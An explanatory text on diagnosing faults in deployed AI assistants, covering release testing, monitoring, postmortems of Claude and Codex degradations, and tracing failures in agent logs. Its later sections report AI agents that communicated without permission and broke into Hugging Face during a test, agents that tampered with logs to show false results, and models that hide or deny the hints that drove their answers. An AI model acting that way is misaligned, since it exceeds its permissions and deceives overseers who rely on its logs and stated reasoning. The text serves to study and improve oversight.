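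A better measure helps more than a larger sample. Suppose the airline grades answers with a model that detects every instance of the new fault but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers. Comparing the share of answers flagged in each version then takes about 6,000 requests per version instead of 310,000. But somebody has to know which fault to tell the grader to look for.

A staged release mainly limits the damage from large faults. If the airline gives the new version to 5 per cent of customers and compares them with the rest, it can detect the 16 per cent fault in under a week. The 0.8 per cent fault would take almost three years to detect, so in practice it will reach everyone. A slower release also delays improvements, and the airline has to run two versions at once.

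A large developer can collect 310,000 requests quickly, but it still needs time to review them. OpenAI completed the full release of GPT-4o in about a day, then spent two days monitoring it. Pausing at 5 per cent of users would have exposed far fewer people, if someone had been willing to give early complaints more weight than the good A/B results.

### Watching the live system

After release, the team can track how often tools return errors, how often the assistant hands a customer to a clerk and how often clerks overrule it. These figures are easy to collect, but the thresholds for raising an alarm need to be set carefully. If the airline compares complaints every day and uses a threshold that chance alone would cross on 5 per cent of days, it has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. A stricter threshold reduces wasted investigations but delays the detection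 of real faults. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a delay.

Silent failures may not affect these figures. Over about eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures while every automatic indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output found about 70 per cent of them. In one, a logging fault put error messages where the model's input should have contained news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system delivered it in a routine digest.

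The study covered one person's system and left out failures that tests had caught, so it cannot show how useful the tests were overall. It does make a good case for reading ordinary output, which Wu now does for half an hour every week. A model can read far more. The one Wu set up to criticise each day's output found real faults, but it also wrongly flagged a text as cut short.

Alarms can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 checks passed for months because each was running an empty piece of code. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which didn't detect the fault. The airline could test its alarms the same way, by putting an outdated refund policy into a test copy of its system and seeing whether anyone gets an alert.

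User reports cost the company almost nothing to receive and can reveal faults that no one inside it imagined. But they arrive after the harm, and only when users recognise that something is wrong. In March 2025, a month before the HH release, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat these emails as an early sign of the sycophancy problem, though the senders were delighted. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases were not limited to the days when HH was live, so they do not show how much harm that update caused.

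### Telling whether a repair worked

To judge a repair, a team has to compare failure rates, not counts. If the airline's wrong refunds fell from 40 in March to 30 in April, but the total number of refunds and cancellations fell from 5,000 to 3,750, the failure rate stayed at 0.8 per cent and the repair achieved nothing.

The team also has to allow for errors that occur in clusters. If errors were independent and averaged 40 a month, the monthly count would usually fall between 28 and 52 by chance alone. If they came in batches of five, because each bad document misled five customers, the usual range would be 12 to 68. A fall from 40 to 25 would therefore look like a success if errors were independent, but could easily be luck if they came in batches. Teams also tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably have been better even without the repair.

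Pan and colleagues show how much it can matter to compare rates rather than counts. They used records from driverless cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019, and counted disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Most disengagements are not crashes, and a car can also do something dangerous without one. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but it also drove by far the most miles, and its rate of 0.083 per 1,000 miles was the lowest. Zoox had only 58 but the highest rate, 0.593 per 1,000 miles.

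To test for reliability growth, which means a failure rate that falls as a team makes repairs, the researchers fitted this model to each company's monthly figures:

*expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)*

A negative β means improvement. Waymo's was −0.021, a fall of about 2 per cent a month, which would add up to roughly 40 per cent over two years. If disengagements were independent, the standard error, which measures how far chance could move the estimate, would be 0.011. The estimate would then be almost twice its standard error, close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

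But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much around the fitted line as independent events would. This is called overdispersion, and it can be caused by clustering or by changes in the routes or the cars. Correcting for it means multiplying the standard error by the square root of that ratio (2.03), which gives 0.016. The range of plausible trends then runs from a fall of about 5 per cent a month to a rise of 1 per cent. Waymo may well have been improving, but these data cannot establish it, and the researchers advise continued monitoring rather than any announcement of progress. The falls at Cruise (−0.072, with a corrected standard error of 0.012) and Pony AI (−0.146, with 0.042) remained statistically significant after the same correction.

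The airline can often test a chatbot repair more quickly by rerunning the recorded questions that produced wrong refunds several times on both the old and repaired versions. This shows whether the repair fixed those cases, but only error rates in live use can show whether it fixed similar cases or caused new errors elsewhere.

### When test results go out of date

Pan and colleagues' rule is that a test result stops counting as evidence once the model, the tools or the documents change, because the parts of a system affect one another. OpenAI saw this with its GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked good on its own.

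Changing a single setting can improve one result and worsen another. When Alcobaça and colleagues switched the model Nemotron from no reasoning to a low level, the share of simulated conversations that failed their completeness test fell from 60.8 to 18 per cent, but failures in looking up the status of a card or request rose from 21.2 to 36.4 per cent. A team that reran only the completeness test would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in lookup failures.

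Test results can become outdated even when the airline changes nothing, because customers start asking about different things and the developer may update the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The airline therefore needs to rerun its 500 test questions on a schedule as well as after each change, and to replace some of them with questions customers have asked recently.

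## Tracing a failure to the serving software, the product or the training

When monitoring shows that an assistant is giving more wrong answers, engineers can look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and checking whether the failures change too. They can do this without understanding the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have used such comparisons to trace faults to serving software, to a product and, in one case, to a reward signal used in training.

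### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the airline's assistant has begun telling more customers that they have 60 days to request a refund. An investigator first needs the full text that the model received in one of those conversations, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the earlier messages. She then reruns the same text under different conditions and looks for patterns in the logs.

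| Comparison | Where a difference points |
|---|---|
| Same model on different chips, or through different cloud services | The serving software or hardware |
| Same question with the airline's product around the model, and without it | The product's prompt, documents or tools |
| Old and new version of the model, prompt or program | Whatever changed between the two |
| System prompt with each line removed in turn | The line whose removal matters |
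| Live answers grouped by user setting | The setting, or the training behind it |

A difference is easy to interpret only if nothing else changed at the same time. If the failure persists on every service and when the model is run outside the product, the cause is probably in the trained weights.

An airline that rents its model can run most of these comparisons itself. It cannot choose the chips, but it can often buy the same model from two cloud services. Comparing model versions is harder, because a provider may change something without changing the version name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists possible reasons, including new serving software, a defence against misuse, and compressed models that cost less to run. It also describes a test for customers of services that return token probabilities along with the answer. If "30" had a probability of about 0.93 every day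 last month and has 0.88 today, something may have changed even though every answer is still "30". The test has to allow for small variations between requests. Only 23 per cent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned these probabilities.

Two runs can also differ by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) develops a statistical test to distinguish such differences from a real decline. An investigator can detect a smaller decline by comparing the answers question by question than by comparing average scores. Suppose an old version answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, and the new version gets 30 of those 400 wrong but 12 of the other 100 right, for a total of 382. If she treats the scores as two separate averages, 80 and 76.4 per cent, she would expect chance to produce a gap this large about one time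 in six. But both versions answered the same questions, so she can look only at the 42 on which they disagreed. Two equally good versions would split those 42 as unevenly as 30 to 12 less than one time in a hundred.

Engineers call removing parts of a prompt "ablation". *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model that calculates how long workers take to finish a puzzle and normally answers 1 hour. The researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time and drew five answers each time. Removing the request to convert the result to other units changed all five answers, mostly to 60. Removing an instruction to report a number smaller than the calculated one changed none. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one answer in five, although the right answer depends entirely on them. With nothing to calculate, the model guessed a small number of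 hours, which usually matched its original answer. A matching guess could also mislead an airline that deleted the refund policy from its assistant's prompt and still got the answer "30 days".

Testing a long prompt line by line is slow. A developer can instead use delta debugging, which the computer scientists Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced to find the smallest cause of a program's failure. The developer cuts the prompt in half and checks whether either half still produces the failure. If one does, the search continues with that half. If neither does, the developer tries removing smaller pieces. The search stops when deleting any remaining line would make the failure disappear. If a single line is responsible, six rounds of halving can find it among 64. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies the method to the worked examples that developers often put in prompts.

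The investigator also has to run each shortened prompt repeatedly when an error is intermittent. If the assistant says "60" in 6 per cent of answers, she needs about 49 runs without the error before she can be 95 per cent confident that shortening the prompt made a difference.

Developers can group live answers by setting without new runs if their logs record the setting, the app version and the server behind each answer. This gives weaker evidence than a rerun, because people who choose a particular setting may also ask different questions.

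### Three overlapping faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. When complaints grew in August 2025, the company first announced a single cause. It said an update of the serving software had made Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). The dates and the model match only one of the three faults Anthropic later described in its postmortem.

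The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the software that assigns requests to servers started sending some short conversations to servers set up for very long ones. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. Two days later the share of misdirected requests peaked at 16 per cent.

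The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even if only 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30 per cent chance of hitting the fault at least once, assuming every request carries the same risk. The actual risk was uneven, because the software tended to send follow-up requests to the same server. Some people had a run of bad answers while others had none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

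On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and also obvious syntax errors in programs. This is the fault that matches the first notice. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

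The hardest fault to diagnose could remove the most probable token before the random draw. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the software loses the first, it rescales the other two so that they add up to 1:

*0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25*

The most likely token now never appears, and a token that should appear 30 per cent of the time appears 75 per cent of the time. Turning off random sampling does not help, because the software then always picks the second most likely token.

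Anthropic first saw this symptom in December 2024, with the random draw turned off, and added a workaround. By August 2025 its engineers had traced it to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could make some steps use more precise 32-bit numbers. Steps that needed to identify the same token as most probable could therefore get different results, and the top token sometimes dropped out. In late August the engineers released code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

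The workaround had also been hiding another fault with the same symptom. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Engineers accepted that it might be inaccurate about the least probable ones, but with certain batch sizes and configurations it returned completely wrong results. The rounding explanation was correct but incomplete, which the engineers discovered only after they removed the workaround.

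The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran just before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reproduced it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs. They confirmed it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

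Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and a small first group of users. The company gives two reasons why its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a program can still pass a test if the model produces one odd token and then corrects it. The scores were also noisy. If misrouted requests got right answers 70 per cent of the time instead of 80 (invented figures), misrouting 16 per cent of requests would lower the average by only 1.6 points, which is less than the roughly 1.8 points by which chance typically moves a score on 500 questions. Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and it promised to run evaluations continuously on the live service.

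Comparing cloud services would have helped to locate these faults, because a fault in the weights would have affected customers of every service in the same way. The corrupted tokens never appeared on Amazon's or Google's services, and the misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's.

### Three changes to one product

When users of Claude Code complained in March and April 2026, Anthropic quickly confirmed that nothing was wrong with the API, which gives developers direct access to the same models. The cause therefore had to be in Claude Code itself.

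One of the three changes was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its own tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many then found the assistant less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change the wrong trade-off.

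The service keeps a temporary copy of text it has already processed, called a cache, so that the next turn of the conversation is faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity the copy is gone, and the service has to process the whole conversation again. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to shorten that work by clearing old reasoning once. Because of the caching bug, it did so again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic believes the constant deletions also prevented the service from reusing its cached copy, which would explain why other users complained of reaching their usage limits too soon.

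The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of small parts of the program and of the whole product, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One affected only the company's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. After fixing the bug on 10 April, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the newer model raises on good code.

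Anthropic added the prompt line on 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have shown no decline.

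The dates also help rule out causes. The prompt line cannot explain a complaint from March. None of the three changes can explain a new problem that began between 10 and 16 April, unless the user had not installed the update.

Meanwhile, outsiders had been investigating. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), gives the same figures and links the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. If he is right, the outsiders described the symptoms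 well but blamed the wrong change, having seen the reasoning text disappear without being able to see the caching bug. benvanik also dates the start of the decline to February, before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes, and this remains unexplained. Anthropic introduced a new model, Opus 4.6, to Claude Code that month, which might have contributed.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to save money. In its postmortem, Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models. That assurance has been harder to rely on since November 2026, when the company admitted that it had secretly limited some AI research on Claude Fable 5 for two days in June (MadRobot, *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects*, 2026).

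### A search that found no main cause

OpenAI faced similar complaints in autumn 2025 about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. To reduce the differences between users, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines, which it took out of service. It found no decline when it tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, the web search option and two months of prompt changes. The team also compared the exact text reaching the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which it judged harmless.

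The engineers concluded that several small problems had added up. A bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens had made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Answers also got worse each time the program summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions used this feature.

Even this search missed a fault. The developer John Zachary Fitch found that since version 0.43, released on 1 October, Codex had been removing settings that other programs use to find their software libraries, which could make programs that Codex launched run very slowly. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and a fix went in the next day. The team's evaluations had covered the affected versions, but a fault that depends on the setup of a user's own computer may never appear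 on a company's test machines.

### Where the goblins came from

A fault in training affects every server and product that uses the model, so comparing servers or removing lines from a prompt will not isolate it. When OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often, it mainly grouped outputs and then examined the training.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the company did not find this alarming. With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, so it looked at where they appeared. Since the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent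 of goblin mentions, the rate of mentions in that setting, compared with the rate everywhere else, was:

*(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78*

A ratio of 78 helps narrow the search for a cause, but it is not evidence enough that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might by itself lead it to mention goblins. People who choose the Nerdy setting may also talk more about fantasy games.

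To test the training, OpenAI's researchers used Codex to examine outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for those that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, while an unbiased signal would do so in about half. Differences between topics cannot explain this result, because the researchers compared answers to the same task. The comparison cannot show whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a playful style that often included them, but training would reinforce the words either way.

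Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other settings. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in every setting, so a behavior learned in one can spread to the others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewards for playfulness make the model mention goblins more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model mentions goblins even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

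OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have reduced them even if the weights stayed the same. GPT-5.5, already in training when OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt against mentioning creatures. For later training, it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the data.

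The evidence for this explanation is strong because the grouping, the rewards, the trend during training and the fine-tuning data all support it. However, OpenAI has not published the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model without that reward. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because anyone can count the word "goblin". The flattery in the GPT-4o update was harder to trace because no single word marks it and several causes acted together. OpenAI does not mention using tools that read a model's internal workings.

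### How ordinary most recorded failures are

Failures that lead to a long public postmortem are unusual. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies all 156 severe incidents recorded between April and June 2025 by a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, but omits the exact number because of company policy. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* gives causes for the 705 user-reported failures described earlier, which involved open models that people run on their own equipment.

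| Sample | Causes | Share with faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Serving engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% | About 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1%, operators' errors 12.7% | 14.5% |
| *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* | Users' hardware and software environment 45.7%, users' configuration 25.4%, software defects 14.3%, data 11.8%, unknown 2.8% | 33.9% |

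By these counts, at least 97 per cent of failures had an ordinary engineering cause. Among the 156 incidents, the most common problem was a serving engine that took too long to answer or ran out of resources. Only about five involved invalid output, which the researchers attribute to wrong settings. But none of the three studies has a category for behaviour that a model learned in training. A researcher who came across the goblins would have had to leave them out, classify them as unknown or put them in another category.

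Wrong output often has an ordinary cause. Of the 705 reports, 239 concerned output that was garbled, repetitive or otherwise incorrect. The researchers attributed 69 of these to the user's environment, such as an incompatible version of a software library, and 70 to the user's settings or code. They attributed another 63 to software defects, often in how a program handles the special markers that structure a conversation, and 37 to damaged files or numerical problems, usually in compressed models. If a model suddenly produces nonsense, it is therefore worth checking the software versions and settings before blaming the training.

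The same symptom can have different causes. Chen and colleagues note that gibberish can come from a faulty chip, and that strange output more generally may come from bad hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or misuse. This probably helps to explain why Microsoft's generative AI incidents took longer to resolve than those in its other cloud services. The averages were 1.12 and 0.65 units of time, though the researchers do not disclose the unit. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of those in other services. In the later sample of 156 incidents, monitors caught about 74 per cent.

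These samples cannot show what share of all wrong answers comes from ordinary faults, because most wrong answers never become incidents. About 74 per cent of the 156 incidents involved the standard error code for a server failure, but a fluent, wrong refund deadline triggers no error code. The 2,000 wrong answers a month in the airline example would probably not appear in Microsoft's records. The 705 reports come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, so they overrepresent problems that look like bugs. Crashes, timeouts and sudden gibberish very likely have ordinary causes. The trained model is a more likely source of a steady rate of plausible false statements than these percentages suggest.

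Published investigations are misleading in a different way, because companies tend to write them after loud public complaints, and usually once they have found a cause. Readers therefore see the puzzling cases but few of the unsolved ones. Anthropic and OpenAI may also find it easier to describe a bug they have fixed than a trained habit they cannot remove. Ordinary incidents get far less attention. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a set of three short notices posted within six minutes on the morning of 27 November, reports that requests were producing errors, that engineers had identified the cause and that a fix was in place, but does not state the cause.

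## Using the model's own account and its internal workings as evidence

Once engineers have ruled out the serving software and the product, the fault is probably in the trained model. They can still examine the log of what the system did, the text the model generated about its reasoning, and the activity inside the network. Logs are the most dependable, although people reading the same log often disagree about where a failure began. A model's stated reasoning frequently leaves out what decided the answer. Researchers have used tools for examining the network to explain some errors convincingly, but in 2025 Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

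### What a log has to contain

Suppose the airline splits refunds among three agents. The first looks up the policy, the second calculates the amount, and the third checks the result before the airline pays. They refund $900 on a ticket that does not qualify. A transcript of what the agents wrote may show where the wrong amount first appears, but not whether the second agent miscalculated or received the wrong policy.

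To measure how much the missing information matters, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, the complete text it received and produced, and any tool call with its inputs, result and status. They also kept each run's task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. They then had language models look for the step that caused the failure. The best method that only read the log found that step in 30 per cent of runs, but in 17 per cent when the researchers withheld the inputs and the description of the system. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, with success rates of 66 per cent with that information and 54 per cent without it.

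An agent that keeps notes between sessions needs a fuller record. Pan and colleagues recommend logging where each stored item came from, how much authority it carries and whether the agent may act on it. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell a rule a manager approved from a sentence a customer typed.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Much research on this problem starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first methods found the marked step in 25.5 per cent of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent in the other.

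The newest methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film in the table and counted five instead of six, and at step 19 the system repeated that count as its final answer. The table was accurate, so the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

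Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of failure. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and inserted an error there, so the right answer was certain. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used long runs that had failed without interference.

| Benchmark | Failures | Average steps | Exact step found by the best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, natural | 22 | 52.7% |
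| Who&When Pro | 12,326, inserted | 7.5 | 80.3% (on a sample of 300) |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural | 156 | 24.1% |

Simply giving a model the whole log worked for about 70 per cent of the inserted errors. On 200 of the long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 to 30 per cent of the steps, depending on the method. The benchmarks also cover different kinds of work, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

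These percentages need a comparison with guessing. If 30 per cent of the marked errors were in the first step, a program that always answered "step one" would score 30 per cent without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a guess based on position. Accuracy in naming the agent at fault needs the same comparison. In LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks would be right 40.3 per cent of the time, while the best method scored 51.1 per cent.

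People find the task hard too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. Shorter runs are easier to mark. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement among the annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) was 0.91 on customer-service logs and 0.674 on longer programming logs.

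Some of the disagreement is about which step to blame. If the airline's first agent retrieves an old policy and the third agent fails to notice, the retrieval is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rules because it introduced the error. Chen and colleagues blame the failed check because the system could still have recovered until then. Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs.

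Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace this judgement with a measurement. They restart the agent many times from each stage of a failed run and count how often it succeeds. If *V* is the chance of success after a given step:

*drop at step t = V(after step t − 1) − V(after step t)*

The figures below are invented. The steps that the table omits leave *V* unchanged.

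| Step | What happened | *V* afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the task | 0.60 | |
| 9 | The agent opens last year's policy | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 14 | It calculates the refund from that policy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | The payment system returns an error | 0 | 0.05 |

The drops add up to the original 0.60, so step 9 accounts for three-quarters of the loss. Someone reading the log might well have picked step 20, where the first error message appears.

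Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed programming runs by an open model, with an average of 331 restarts per run. They then asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. The chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the marked steps, and the models picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of 188 answers. GPT-6 Astra reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded, while a human annotator did so in only one. The researchers also checked ten human labels, and the chance of success did not fall at five of them. Restarting the agent at the point found by measurement raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it where a model had placed the mistake slightly lowered the rate.

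The measurements are rough because the researchers used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a marked step. If the true chance of success fell from 0.55 to 0.45, that many restarts would show no fall about a third of the time, so some of the marked steps that showed no fall probably did a little damage. The method also cannot diagnose a consistent fault. If an agent opens the old policy every time, its chance of success is zero from the start and the curve is flat. The researchers therefore used only tasks that the agent completed in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of their original 150.

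Restarting also requires an exact copy of the conditions at each step. The researchers could recreate only 74 per cent of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. The airline would need a copy of its booking system in which a repeated refund moves no money.

### Inferring a motive from the records

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test communicated without permission and jointly broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion from the obvious explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

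Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company published its own account the same day, but METR had not seen or checked it.

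The investigators sorted the messages by subject, traced many of them to the agents that had sent them, and compared them with those agents' reasoning. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers themselves. But the agents treated these answers as unusable because they assumed in their reasoning that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them, though OpenAI had built no such check. Stolen answers would therefore have been less useful to them than information about the scorer. The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack fit this. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining login details.

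This is a good argument, because the agents' actions and writing point to the same motive, but the records behind it have gaps. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had tampered with the log to show a false result for a command. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a forum post, points out that the investigators' evidence had no protection comparable to the digital signatures that some agents had started using on their messages. A deployer should keep its logs where its agents cannot write to them.

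AI agents did most of the reading for the investigators. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had plainly been deceptive. METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, and is less confident in its findings than it would be for a simpler incident.

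A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objects that this approach would fail if the models were colluding. METR concedes that it could not exclude deception by its AI analysts. The reader also complains that the investigators could not experiment on the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident and closed it to researchers. The natural test of motive would be to see whether agents that knew exactly how the scorer worked still attacked anyone. If they did not, METR's explanation would be much more secure.

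### What stated reasoning leaves out

METR's conclusion depends partly on the agents' written reasons, which are often incomplete. In an early experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The texts that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

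In a second experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The absence of a factor from the reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a stray note in the airline's prompt decides 20 of 100 answers, and the reasoning text mentions the note in five of those and in none of the others. Of the 95 answers without a mention, 15 still depend on the note, so the absence of a mention lowers the probability that the note decided an answer only from 20 to about 16 per cent.

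Asking models directly may not help. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extended the experiment by asking models to point out anything unusual in the prompt. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed it.

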